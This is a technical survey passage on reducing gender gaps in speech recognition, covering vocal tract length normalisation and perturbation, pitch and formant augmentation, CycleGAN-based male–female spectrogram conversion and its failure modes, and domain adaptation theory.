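Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) stretches or compresses the frequency axis of each person's spectrogram so that everyone seems to have a vocal tract of about the same length. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) credits the idea to Wakita, who published it in 1977, and describes intensive work on it in the 1990s and 2000s. An early system needed more than five minutes of speech to find how much to stretch or compress the axis for one speaker. The method in *A Frequency Warping Approach to Speaker Normalization* (Lee and Rose, 1998) needed only a single utterance of a few seconds.

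Their training procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the training speakers into two halves and train an acoustic model on one half.
2. Warp the speech of each person in the other half by 13 different factors, from 0.88 to 1.12 in steps of 0.02.
3. Keep the factor that makes the person's speech most probable under the model, given the correct transcript.
4. Swap the halves and repeat until the factors settle, then train a final model on everyone's warped speech.

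The chosen factor is the α that maximises P(X_α | λ, W), where X_α is the warped speech, λ the acoustic model and W the words. A new speaker's speech has no transcript, so the recogniser first transcribes the unwarped speech, uses this rough text as W to find α, and then transcribes the warped version. Warping takes little computation because Lee and Rose moved and resized the mel frequency bands instead of altering the audio.

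The procedure does not use the speaker's sex, but the factors averaged 1.00 for men and 0.94 for women, so women's speech was more often compressed towards lower frequencies. The difference is much smaller than the tube model implies, since turning a 14.5 cm tract into a 17.5 cm one takes a factor of 0.83. One reason is that the search did not try factors below 0.88. Another is that the procedure chooses the factor that best fits the acoustic model, which had already been trained on speech from both sexes.

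The factor can also reflect influences other than anatomy. Pye and Woodland, in *Experiments in Speaker Normalisation and Adaptation for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, tested VTLN on recordings from unfamiliar microphones and found that nearly every speaker's factor shifted towards compression. They concluded that VTLN was partly correcting for the recording conditions. A fall in errors after VTLN is therefore imperfect evidence that vocal tract length caused those errors.

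Lee and Rose used strings of digits that people in American shopping malls had read over the telephone. Pye and Woodland used sentences read aloud, with a large vocabulary, and trained on either 14 or 66 hours of speech.

| Test | WER without VTLN | WER with VTLN | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone digits | 3.4% | 2.7% | about 20% |
| Large vocabulary, 14 hours, clean recordings | 13.6% | 12.2% | 10% |
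| Large vocabulary, 14 hours, unfamiliar microphones | 13.9% | 11.8% | 15% |
| Large vocabulary, 66 hours, first test set | 9.35% | 8.63% | 8% |
| Large vocabulary, 66 hours, second test set | 9.07% | 8.43% | 7% |

Allowing only three factors instead of 13 still achieved most of the gain on digits, with a WER of 2.9%. Training one model on men and another on women also gave 2.9%, but needed twice as many parameters. Pye and Woodland report that separate models for men and women reduced errors by only 2% on the clean large-vocabulary test. Much of the variation VTLN corrects must therefore be among people of the same sex.

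Bacchiani also set the factor more directly, by comparing a speaker's median formant with the median for the whole dataset. On TIMIT, this raised the share of correctly classified speech sounds from 43.6% to between 45.2% and 45.6%, depending on the formant used.

VTLN helped less as the training data grew. Pye and Woodland had expected this, and Eide and Gish also found their version of VTLN most helpful when training speech was scarce. The comparison between 14 and 66 hours doesn't isolate the effect of more data, because the larger training set came with a larger model and different test sentences. But it fits the idea that a recogniser with enough examples learns to cope with different vocal tracts without normalisation.

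These experiments don't show how much VTLN changed the gender gap. Lee and Rose break down their error rates by type of telephone handset, and Pye and Woodland by test set, but neither pair gives separate rates for men and women. Both pairs also trained their recognisers on speech from both sexes. Lee and Rose's training data included 372 men and 341 women, so VTLN had no large imbalance to compensate for.

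### Random warping during training

VTLN removes variety from the speech, but in 2013 Navdeep Jaitly and Geoffrey Hinton proposed using the same operation to add it. Their method, vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP), warps each training recording by a random factor, so the recogniser is trained on more kinds of voices than the dataset contains. When someone uses the recogniser, VTLP needs no search for the right factor and no second pass over the speech.

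Multiplying every frequency by the same factor would push part of the spectrogram past its upper edge or leave an empty strip there. *Vocal Tract Length Warped Features for Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2025) gives a common solution, which applies the factor only up to a boundary frequency b and then fits the rest into the remaining space below the maximum m:

- for f ≤ b: new frequency = αf
- for f > b: new frequency = αb + (f − b)(m − αb)/(m − b)

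With α = 0.9, a boundary of 4,800 Hz and a maximum of 8,000 Hz, a formant at 3,000 Hz moves to 2,700 Hz and the boundary moves to 4,320 Hz. Above the boundary, the axis stretches by a factor of 1.15, so 8,000 Hz does not move.

Warping moves the harmonics along with the formants, so it also changes the apparent pitch. VTLN and VTLP therefore cannot show whether it is the pitch or the formants that matter. Separating the two requires a method that can change one without the other.

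### Changing pitch and formants separately

In *No Pitch Left Behind*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) designed a method of altering voices specifically to address the gender gap. They trained an end-to-end recogniser on 504 hours of TED talks, in which women spoke about 30% of the segments. During training, their software altered some of the segments at random before passing them to the recogniser.

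To change the pitch, the software finds the median fundamental frequency of a segment, draws a new median at random (averaging 250 Hz for a female target and 140 Hz for a male one), and scales the whole pitch curve to match. For example, if a man's median is 125 Hz and the new one is 250 Hz, every pitch value doubles and the sentence keeps its intonation pattern. PSOLA, a standard technique, does this by cutting the sound into short overlapping pieces, in step with the vibration of the vocal folds, and placing them closer together or further apart. The formants hardly change, because they depend on the shape of each piece.

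The software moves the formants by changing the sampling rate, which works like playing a recording at the wrong speed. The factor is 1.2 for a female target, almost exactly the ratio from the tube model, and 0.8 for a male target. Resampling also changes pitch and duration, so the software then uses PSOLA to restore both.

Fucci and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which segments to alter. The "Random" policy alters half of all segments and gives each of those a male or female target with equal probability. When the target matches the speaker's sex, only the pitch changes. The policy raises the share of female-sounding speech from 30% to 40%. The "Opposite" policy makes 30% of women's segments sound male and 70% of men's sound female.

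With the probabilities Fucci and colleagues give, the Opposite policy makes 70% of the speech sound female, although they say it balances the sexes perfectly. Women's unaltered segments make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the data and men's converted segments 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Converting half of each group's segments would give an even split, but when they tried this setting, WER on the validation data was higher (11.30% against 10.92%).

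They tested the recognisers on two sets of talks, one of 27 and one of 12. The table shows WER, with the gap in percentage points.

| Training | 27 talks, women / men | Gap | 12 talks, women / men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered voices | 8.51% / 10.79% | −2.28 | 8.72% / 6.59% | +2.13 |
| VTLP | 8.61% / 11.03% | −2.42 | 9.04% / 7.61% | +1.43 |
| Random policy | 7.67% / 10.50% | −2.83 | 8.10% / 6.62% | +1.48 |
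| Opposite policy | 7.70% / 10.59% | −2.89 | 8.40% / 7.02% | +1.38 |

The Random policy reduced women's errors by 9.9% on the larger set and 7.1% on the smaller one. On the smaller set, where women had started with more errors than men, this closed 31% of the gap with almost no increase in men's errors. On the larger set, women had started with fewer errors than men, so the improvement widened the gap. Fucci and colleagues suspect that accents explain the different starting points. The men in the larger set had accents from Northern Europe to Kenya, while three of the five women who weren't American were native speakers from Canada or Australia.

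VTLP narrowed the gap on the smaller set slightly more than the Random policy did, but only because it raised men's WER by a full point. Women's errors rose too. One possible reason for the poor result is that Fucci and colleagues limited the warp factor to between 0.9 and 1.1, about half the difference between the two tubes. VTLP also warps speech regardless of the speaker's sex, so it wouldn't have made female-sounding speech much more common.

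The smaller set has only 12 speakers, so the size of the gap is a rough estimate. Differences between training methods are more reliable, because every recogniser transcribed the same recordings. The improvement in recognising women's speech with the Random policy was statistically significant on both sets.

To find out which alteration helped, Fucci and colleagues removed parts of the Random policy. Without the formant shifts, women's errors still fell by 6.2% on the larger set and 4.5% on the smaller one, so pitch changes alone achieved about 63% of the benefit. When the pitch also had to stay within the speaker's own male or female range, the improvement for women shrank to 0.6% on the larger set but remained 4.5% on the smaller one. Fucci and colleagues conclude that moving voices across the male and female ranges is essential. The results for women support this only on the larger set,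 but on both sets men had more errors when pitch changed only within each range than when no voices were altered.

These results are the best evidence here that pitch by itself affects a recogniser trained mostly on men's speech. They are weaker evidence about formants, because Fucci and colleagues did not test formant shifts without pitch shifts.

### Widely spaced harmonics

High pitch could cause errors for two reasons. The recogniser may have been trained on too few high voices, or a high voice may contain less information about its formants.

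The second possibility follows from how vowels are produced. A spectrogram shows the formant pattern only at the voice's harmonics. A voice with a pitch of 140 Hz has 25 harmonics up to 3,500 Hz, while a voice at 250 Hz has 14, so the spectrogram samples the same pattern at little more than half as many points. A formant can lie as far as 125 Hz from the nearest harmonic in the higher voice, compared with 70 Hz in the lower one.

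Suppose two vowels have first formants at 480 and 620 Hz. In the 140 Hz voice, the harmonic closest to the formant is at 420 Hz for the first vowel and 560 Hz for the second, but in the 250 Hz voice it is at 500 Hz for both. The recogniser then has to tell the vowels apart by smaller clues, such as the relative strength of the harmonics at 500 and 750 Hz. This is easier in natural speech, because the harmonics sweep across the formant as the pitch rises and falls.

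Fucci and colleagues found some of their largest improvements, around 10% or more, for women speaking at 270 to 280 Hz. Recognition of men also improved considerably at 180 and 220 Hz, which are unusually high for them, and at 100 to 110 Hz, where harmonics are close together. Unfamiliar pitches explain this pattern better than missing information from sparse harmonics, which training on more high voices would do little to fix. However, the test sets contain few words at some of these pitches.

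Other evidence suggests that high pitch alone does not make speech much harder to recognise. Across languages, Attanasio and colleagues found that average pitch was seldom correlated with the gender gap. In *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders*, recognisers made fewer errors on women's speech in heavy noise, where the average WER was 61.4% for women and 70.2% for men. When speech and noise were equally strong, the rates were 27.2% and 31.6%. However, the recordings had first gone through noise-reduction software, which left less noise in women's vowels than in men's, so women's lower error rates may come from the software rather than the recognisers.

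Shifting the pitch of the same test recordings up and down in steps, with the formants fixed, would measure the effect of pitch directly. This experiment would need a control for the distortion that the processing adds.

### Large models and recent uses

A recogniser can learn to handle different vocal tracts without an explicit correction. In a mel spectrogram with 80 bands up to 8,000 Hz, the first three formants of the 17.5 cm and 14.5 cm tubes differ by about three, four and five bands. Some networks apply the same pattern detectors at neighbouring frequencies, so they respond similarly when a formant shifts slightly. A large network can also learn several versions of each vowel if its training data includes enough voices of each kind.

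The experiments with pre-trained models are consistent with this, since leaving one sex out of the fine-tuning data raised errors far less than leaving it out of all training. Correcting for vocal tract length can only reduce the errors that differences in vocal tract length still cause, and a model like Whisper may make few of these.

A direct test would compress the frequency axis for women's recordings, stretch it for men's by a similar amount, and compare a current recogniser's errors before and after. If the model has learned to handle both women's and men's voices, neither change should reduce its errors.

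Recent work has mostly used these methods in other ways. *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias* (2023) applies VTLN to Dutch end-to-end recognisers with a wider range of warping factors, 0.80 to 1.20, to allow for children's even shorter vocal tracts. *Vocal Tract Length Warped Features for Spoken Keyword Spotting* trains a network to detect keywords in randomly warped speech, then scores each new recording at 21 warping factors.

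*Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) uses VTLP because surgery can change the shape of the vocal tract. It describes VTLP as consistently helpful for typical speech, but the TED talk experiment contradicts this. *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026) combines VTLP with pitch shifts and other changes to prepare a recogniser for disordered speech. It cautions that these alterations widen the range of training voices but don't reproduce how the disorders affect speech.

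The same limit applies to turning a man's voice into a woman's, because rules for pitch and formants leave other differences, such as breathiness, largely unchanged. Changing those too requires either many more rules or a network that learns the differences from examples.

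## How a generative network converts spectrograms between male and female speech

Ideally, a network would learn the differences between male and female speech by comparing pairs of recordings with the same words, timing and emphasis, one spoken by a man and one by a woman. No such pairs exist, because a man and a woman reading the same sentence stretch different syllables. The fortieth slice of one spectrogram may fall in a vowel while the fortieth slice of the other falls in the next consonant. Traditional voice conversion methods still relied on parallel recordings, in which speakers read the same sentences, and Hosseini-Asl and colleagues describe such recordings as difficult to obtain.

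CycleGAN does not need parallel recordings, in which men and women say the same sentences. The method comes from image processing. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) used it to turn horses into zebras and summer landscapes into winter ones in photographs. A spectrogram, like an image, is a grid of numbers, so the same kind of network can convert it with few changes.

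### Two generators and two discriminators

A generator takes a spectrogram and outputs another of the same size. CycleGAN trains two generators together. Here, G converts men's speech into women's, and R does the reverse.

There are also two discriminators, D_W for women's speech and D_M for men's. Each estimates the probability that a spectrogram comes from a real recording and not from a generator.

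Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the training program adjusts D_W to score real spectrograms of women's speech higher than converted spectrograms of men's speech. In the second, it keeps D_W fixed and adjusts G so that the converted spectrograms score higher. Because the score depends smoothly on every cell of the spectrogram, the program can calculate how a small change in each cell's energy would affect the score, then trace those effects back to G's settings. The program trains R and D_M in the same two steps.

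The adversarial loss expresses both steps in one formula, where x is a man's spectrogram, y is a woman's, and E means the average over a collection:

L_adv(G, D_W) = E[log D_W(y)] + E[log(1 − D_W(G(x)))]

Training changes D_W to raise this loss and G to lower it. If D_W scores real recordings 0.9 and converted ones 0.1, the loss is ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 = −0.21. If D_W cannot tell them apart and scores everything 0.5, the loss is −1.39, the lowest value G can reach against the best possible discriminator.

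The formula works badly early in training, when converted speech is easy to detect. At a score of 0.01, a small rise in the score changes log(1 − D) about a hundred times less than it changes log D, so G gets very little guidance. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues therefore trained their generators to raise log D instead, which has the same aim. Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which they found more stable.

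### The round trip

A generator can produce convincing women's speech that has nothing to do with its input, because D_W never compares the output with the original. It could turn every man's "good morning" into a woman's "where is the station?" without penalty. Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many mappings would produce the right overall collection of outputs. In practice, training with the adversarial loss alone often ends in mode collapse, where the generator gives the same output for every input.

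One CycleGAN experiment converted street photographs into maps that label each pixel as road, tree, building and so on. A generator trained with the adversarial loss alone produced the same map for every photograph. It still labelled 53% of pixels correctly, presumably because most street scenes have a similar layout, while the full CycleGAN labelled 58% correctly. When accuracy was averaged over the types of object, the generator scored 11%, half the full CycleGAN's 22%.

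CycleGAN addresses the problem by requiring a round trip to return the original. Converting a man's spectrogram with G and the result with R should give back the man's spectrogram, and the same should hold in the other direction. The cycle loss adds up the absolute differences between the cells:

L_cyc(G, R) = E[‖R(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E[‖G(R(y)) − y‖₁]

A generator that turned every input into the same sentence would now have a high loss, since R could not know which original to restore. The full objective is a weighted sum:

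L = L_adv(G, D_W) + L_adv(R, D_M) + w × L_cyc(G, R)

Zhu and colleagues set the weight w to 10. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues do not state the weight they used for speech.

### Why a generator may copy its input

The cycle loss is zero if both generators output exactly what they receive, because the original then comes back from the round trip unchanged. Only the discriminators discourage this, by giving low scores to men's speech presented as women's.

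Suppose, as a made-up example, that real conversion scores 0.5 with each discriminator but leaves an average round-trip difference of 0.1 per cell in each direction. The adversarial loss is then −ln 0.5 for each generator, and the cycle loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 2. Copying the input has no cycle loss, so its total loss depends only on how well the discriminators detect it.

| Behaviour of the generators | Adversarial part | Weighted cycle part | Total |
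|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversion, score 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Copying, strong discriminators (score 0.05) | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Copying, weak discriminators (score 0.3) | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Lower totals are better, so strong discriminators favour real conversion and weak ones favour copying.

A discriminator is likely to be weak when one collection of speech is small. *Augmented Cyclic Adversarial Learning for Low Resource Domain Adaptation* (Hosseini-Asl, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) explains that a large discriminator will memorise the few examples, while one restricted enough to avoid this will hardly react to differences between real and converted speech. TIMIT's collection of female speech is small. Under the training and test split suggested in NIST's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, the training portion has 326 men but only 136 women, who supply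 little more than an hour of speech.

Copying also occurs with images. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, the generator made only minimal changes. They suspected this was because its architecture suits changes of colour and texture better than changes of shape. *Continuous Methods* (2022) attributes copying more generally to the cycle loss, which favours the smallest changes that satisfy the discriminators because these are the easiest to reverse.

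Generators can also change too much. Zhu and colleagues found that their network often turned paintings of daytime scenes into photographs of sunsets, since neither loss penalised a change of colour. They added an identity loss, which penalises G for changing an input that already belongs to its target collection. For speech, G would have to leave women's recordings unchanged while still converting men's. According to Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, an earlier CycleGAN for voice conversion by Kaneko and Kameoka was stable only with this loss and with squared errors.

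### Three discriminators for three frequency bands

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on male and female speech from TIMIT, with one discriminator per sex. The generator learned to copy its input unless they trained the discriminator beforehand. Even with this pretraining, the generator left some frequency bands of the source almost unchanged. The converted spectrograms also had a checkerboard pattern, which made the speech sound noisy and unnatural. This pattern is a common fault of layers that enlarge a grid by placing patches that overlap unevenly.

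They solved this by dividing the spectrogram into three frequency bands and giving each its own discriminator. Each time slice covers 20 milliseconds, or 320 measurements at 16,000 per second. The Fourier transform turns these into energies at 161 frequencies, 50 Hz apart. The three bands contain 53, 53 and 55 of these frequencies, so counting from the lowest, they cover 0 to 2,600 Hz, 2,650 to 5,250 Hz, and 5,300 to 8,000 Hz. The lowest band contains the most prominent harmonics and usually the first two formants, while the hiss of an "s" is mostly in the upper bands.

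A single discriminator produces one score for the whole spectrogram. If the low frequencies reveal that a recording is converted, the score can depend almost entirely on them, and the generator gets little information about what is wrong higher up. With three discriminators, the generator has to raise the sum

log D_W1(G(x)) + log D_W2(G(x)) + log D_W3(G(x))

and a band that it merely copied keeps that sum low. Each sex has its own three discriminators, six in all, but there are still only two generators.

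The generators use a design called U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid to a quarter of its height and width, so that each value summarises a larger area, and its second half restores the original size. Connections between the halves carry fine detail past the shrunken stage, which helps preserve the words but also makes it easy to copy the input almost unchanged.

With three discriminators, the generators learned to convert speech without pretraining, and the checkerboard pattern was much weaker. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues say the main visible change is in texture. Men's spectrograms vary smoothly with frequency and women's have sharp peaks, so the generators smooth women's speech and add peaks to men's. The short slices probably explain much of this difference. A 20-millisecond slice blurs together harmonics only 100 Hz apart, as in a low male voice, but shows those of a 200 Hz voice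 as separate peaks.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues compared only one full-range discriminator with three that each covered a narrow frequency band, so the experiment does not show whether dividing the frequencies or adding discriminators helped. Three discriminators have more capacity than one and give the generator more varied feedback, even if each processes the whole spectrogram. Testing three full-range discriminators would separate the two explanations.

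The recogniser takes the converted spectrogram directly, without needing it turned back into sound. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues reconstructed the sound only to judge its quality by ear, using the Griffin-Lim algorithm to estimate the timing information that a spectrogram leaves out.

### Replacing the exact round trip with a recogniser

Speech recognition does not need an exact round trip. If a man's "oversight" comes back slightly hoarser but still clear, the cycle loss penalises the hoarseness even though it does not matter for the transcript. The augmented cyclic model in the second paper by Hosseini-Asl and colleagues removes this penalty and instead uses a recogniser to check the content.

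The model has one recogniser for men's speech, M_M, and one for women's, M_W. For a man's recording x with transcript t, it makes two checks:

1. After the round trip, M_M should still produce the right transcript, so training lowers the error of M_M(R(G(x))) compared with t.
2. Halfway through, M_W should already produce the right transcript from the converted speech, so training also lowers the error of M_W(G(x)) compared with t.

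Women's recordings go through the same checks in the other direction. The discriminators remain, again divided by frequency band for speech. The second check protects the words more directly because it tests the converted speech itself. With only the first check, G could garble a word as long as R could restore it.

The researchers tested the parts of the model on images of digits, converting photographs of house numbers into handwriting with only ten handwritten examples of each digit. A classifier trained on the unconverted photographs and those examples recognised 85.6% of handwritten test digits. With photographs converted by an ordinary CycleGAN, accuracy fell to 45.5%, and with the augmented model it rose to 93.9%. The ordinary CycleGAN must have damaged the digits or turned some into others, because merely copying the photographs, which the researchers warn can happen when data are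 scarce, would have left accuracy near 85.6%. The recogniser checks are designed to prevent this kind of error.

These checks need transcripts, and the version for transcribed data uses them for both sexes. In the TIMIT experiment, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues started with a recogniser already trained on each sex. Someone who has transcribed women's speech could instead add it to the training data, so the model has to outperform that approach. A second version needs no transcripts of women's speech. It converts women's speech into men's, transcribes the result with M_M, and treats this output as the correct text. Any mistakes in that text become part of the training data for M_W.

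### Separating content from speaker

CycleGAN converts a spectrogram without identifying which parts belong to the words and which to the voice, whereas other designs try to separate the two first.

*Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled and Interpretable Representations from Sequential Data* (Hsu, Zhang and Glass, 2017) separates the characteristics of the speaker and microphone from the speech sounds by how quickly they change. A speaker's pitch range and the sound of the microphone stay much the same throughout a recording, while the speech sounds change several times a second. The model is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses data into a few numbers, with some random variation, and a decoder network reconstructs the data from them. It divides each recording into 200-millisecond segments, about the length of a syllable, and describes each with two sets of numbers,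 z₁ and z₂.

The training objective includes a penalty that keeps the z₂ values of all segments in a recording close to an average specific to that recording, and keeps z₁ values close to zero in every recording. Storing a rapidly changing speech sound in z₂ would move z₂ away from the recording's average and raise the penalty, so such information tends to go into z₁. Steady traits such as pitch range fit well in z₂.

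The penalty alone would also allow every recording to have the same average, in which case z₂ would carry no information. Hsu and colleagues prevent this by adding a term that requires z₂ to identify which recording a segment came from.

The model can convert a voice by passing the z₁ of a man's recording and the z₂ of a woman's to the decoder. Hsu and colleagues used a simpler method for speech recognition, discarding z₂ and training the recogniser on z₁ instead of the spectrogram. The recogniser was trained only on men's speech, but the autoencoder learned from untranscribed speech of both sexes, without gender labels.

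The separation was good but incomplete. Hsu and colleagues tried to verify speakers' identities from each set of numbers, setting the threshold so that false acceptances and false rejections were equally common. With one version of the model, the error rate was 2.4% using z₂ and 22.5% using z₁. Guessing would give 50%, so z₁ still contained a fair amount of information about the speaker. A recogniser that uses z₁ can therefore react to differences between male and female voices.

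In *Unsupervised Speech Domain Adaptation Based on Disentangled Representation Learning*, Park, Oh and Park (2019) use the losses of CycleGAN to train a model that separates speech into two parts. For each sex, a context encoder extracts what conversion should preserve, and a domain encoder summarises in eight numbers what it should change. The women's decoder converts a man's speech using the context of his recording and a domain description for women's speech. During training, the model draws this description at random from a normal distribution, and an extra loss trains the domain encoder to recover it from the converted speech.

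The domain description enters the decoder through adaptive instance normalisation. The decoder first shifts and rescales each of its internal channels (grids of intermediate values) to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then gives each channel a new average and spread, which it calculates from the domain description:

new value = spread × (old value − channel average) / channel standard deviation + new average

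The conversion changes the overall level and range of a channel but keeps its pattern over time and frequency, which should hold most of the content. Further losses train the model to recover the context after a conversion and to rebuild a recording from its own context and domain.

Park and colleagues developed the two-encoder model to remove background noise, a task in which an ordinary CycleGAN damaged the speech so much that recognition was worse than with no processing. But for converting between male and female speech, the ordinary CycleGAN led to slightly fewer errors than the two-encoder model. Park and colleagues attribute this to its simpler encoder, which is easier to train. Separating speech from the rest of the recording may also help less here than in noise removal, because converting a voice changes the speech itself.

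More recent voice converters preserve content in other ways. *VCTR* (2025) uses only one generator and does not convert the speech back. Its loss trains the generator to make each small patch of the output spectrogram have more in common with the input patch at the same position than with other patches. *CycleFlow* (2025) keeps the cycle but uses flow matching, which turns one kind of data into another through many small steps. *LatentVoiceGrad* (2025) uses flow matching and diffusion, a related method that gradually turns noise into data.

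### Two ways to use a converter

Suppose a recogniser was trained only on men's speech and must now transcribe women's. A developer can use G to convert the training recordings to female speech, keep their transcripts, and retrain the recogniser on the converted recordings. The developer can also leave the recogniser unchanged and use R to convert each woman's speech to male speech before transcribing it. CycleGAN provides both generators, so Hosseini-Asl and colleagues could test both options. A third option is to use the features of Hsu and colleagues.

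| Approach | Needed for training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the training speech and retrain | Transcribed men's speech, untranscribed women's speech, and the means to retrain the recogniser | Only the recogniser |
| Convert incoming speech | A finished recogniser, and untranscribed speech from men and women | The converter, the recogniser, and a way to decide whose speech to convert |
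| Use content features | Untranscribed speech from both sexes, transcribed men's speech, and a recogniser trained on the features | The feature encoder and the recogniser, for every speaker |

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues consider the second approach more widely applicable because it leaves the recogniser unchanged. It could suit a company that buys its recogniser. However, many commercial services accept only audio, so the company would have to turn the converted spectrogram back into sound, which can add distortion.

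Deciding whose speech to convert is also difficult in a working product. The TIMIT and WSJ tests used the datasets' labels to identify the women, but a product has no such labels and would need software to guess the speaker's sex from the voice. The software would sometimes guess wrong, and a two-way choice suits neither non-binary speakers nor anyone else whose voice lies between the male and female averages. Converting everyone would avoid the guess, but R would then have to leave men's speech unchanged, which ordinary CycleGAN training does not require.

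Retraining avoids this decision, because a recogniser trained on both original and converted speech can transcribe anyone. It can also learn to handle the converter's flaws, such as checkerboard patterns, which a fixed recogniser was not trained on and may mistake for part of a speech sound. But retraining makes lost content more damaging. If G turns an "s" into an "f" while the transcript still has "s", the recogniser learns from a wrong example, which can affect every later user, whereas the same error in incoming speech affects only one transcript.

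### An upper limit on the error

Both approaches are forms of domain adaptation, which means making a model trained on one kind of data, the source, work on another kind, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error. It applies to classifiers that choose between two answers, so the example here is a classifier that distinguishes two vowels, with men's speech as the source and women's as the target. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of small samples, the bound is

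ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the error rates of classifier h on women's and men's speech;
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two groups' speech, explained below;
- λ is the lowest possible sum of the two error rates for any single classifier of the kind under consideration.

Any two classifiers disagree at one rate on men's speech and at another, possibly equal, rate on women's. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of classifiers.

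The proof has three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest sum of errors. When h is wrong about a woman's vowel, either h* is also wrong or the two classifiers disagree, so h's error on women is at most h*'s error on women plus their rate of disagreement on women's speech. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement on men's speech. On men's speech, they can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so the rate there is at most the sum of their errors on men. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

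Suppose h misclassifies 5% of men's vowels. The best single classifier has error rates of 3% on men and 4% on women, so λ is 7%. If the pair of classifiers with the largest gap disagrees on 10% of men's vowels and 30% of women's, half the divergence is 20 points. The error on women's vowels is then at most 5 + 20 + 7 = 32%. A converter that reduces the 20 points to 2 lowers this limit to 14% if λ stays the same.

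A CycleGAN discriminator addresses the middle term of the bound. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. If the best such classifier misclassifies 10% of each collection, their formula gives 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. If it misclassifies half of each, the divergence is zero. Generators therefore reduce the measured difference between the groups when they produce spectrograms on which the discriminators do no better than chance. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, list the multi-discriminator CycleGAN among the applications that the bound inspired.

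The bound helps show how conversion can go wrong, but it does not predict a recogniser's word error rate, because it covers choices between two answers and a recogniser outputs whole sequences. Conversion can change λ, the third term, and measuring λ requires transcripts from both groups. A developer with no women's transcripts can therefore see the first two terms fall without noticing that λ has risen.

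### Matching collections with mismatched sounds

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which λ rises as far as it can. The source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have the label 1. The target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have the label 1. All other points have the label 0. The rule "1 if the point lies between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every point correctly, so λ is 0.

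Adding 1 to every source point and subtracting 1 from every target point spreads both groups evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator could tell them apart. But a point at 0.7 has the label 1 if it came from the source (from −0.3) and 0 if it came from the target (from 1.7). Whatever a classifier answers, it is wrong for one of the groups, so the two error rates always add up to 100% and lowering one raises the other.

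The cycle loss does not rule out this kind of mistake. If a language had only two sounds, "ee" and "ah", which were equally common and occurred in random order, G could turn every male "ee" into a female "ah" and every male "ah" into a female "ee", and R could do the reverse. Every converted sound would be wrong, but both losses would be as low as possible, because the converted speech would have the right mix of convincing female sounds and every round trip would return the original exactly.

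*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) describes the general problem. If g is the correct conversion and m is any rearrangement that leaves the source collection as a whole unchanged, then applying m and then g fits the target collection as well as g alone. In the paper's example, existing methods for converting between handwritten digits and rotated digits turn some digits into others. Zhu and colleagues saw the same problem in street scenes, where their network sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. Newer methods also have this problem, as *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) shows for flow matching.

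Real speech offers some protection against swapped vowels, because some sounds are far more common than others and they follow one another in regular patterns. Swapping every "ee" with "ah" would therefore create many sequences that no woman says. A discriminator can detect these if it processes long enough stretches, but the 20-slice segments that Park and colleagues used cover about a fifth of a second, which leaves little context. The cycle loss's tendency towards small changes, which causes copying, also helps to preserve the words, since the smallest change that makes a man's "ee" sound female usually turns it into a woman's "ee".

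Extra information can remove the ambiguity. As its title indicates, *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* argues that one known match between the collections can be enough. For speech, this might be a sentence that a man and a woman have both read. The transcripts in the augmented cyclic model are a stricter check, because training penalises any swap that the recogniser can detect.

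### Information hidden in the converted data

Even if a network reconstructs the original perfectly, the converted version may not visibly contain the original content. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained a CycleGAN to convert aerial photographs into street maps and back. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The roof was plain grey in the map, but the dots reappeared in exactly the right places when the network converted the map back into a photograph.

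The generator had stored the dots in the map as faint, rapid variations that people cannot see. Chu and colleagues confirmed this by adding random noise to the map at about 1% of the full brightness range, which changed the reconstructed photograph nearly as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also ruined the reconstruction.

They explain that a map contains less detail than a photograph, so many photographs correspond to the same map. The cycle loss still penalizes any difference from the original photograph, and the network can reduce that loss by hiding information in the map. Male and female speech are much closer in complexity than maps and photographs, but the smoothing of women's spectrograms could have a similar effect. If R removes the sharp peaks of a woman's harmonics, G can restore them exactly only if the smoothed spectrogram still encodes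 their positions, and a faint trace would be enough.

Hidden information about pitch would do little harm to a transcript, but hidden information about speech sounds could make it wrong. For example, R could turn a woman's "s" into something a recogniser would transcribe as "f", along with a faint trace that lets G restore the "s". The transcript would then be wrong even though the reconstruction was perfect. Adding a little noise to the converted speech before G converts it back would test for this, since a reconstruction that depends on faint traces should fail. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report no such test for either of their models.

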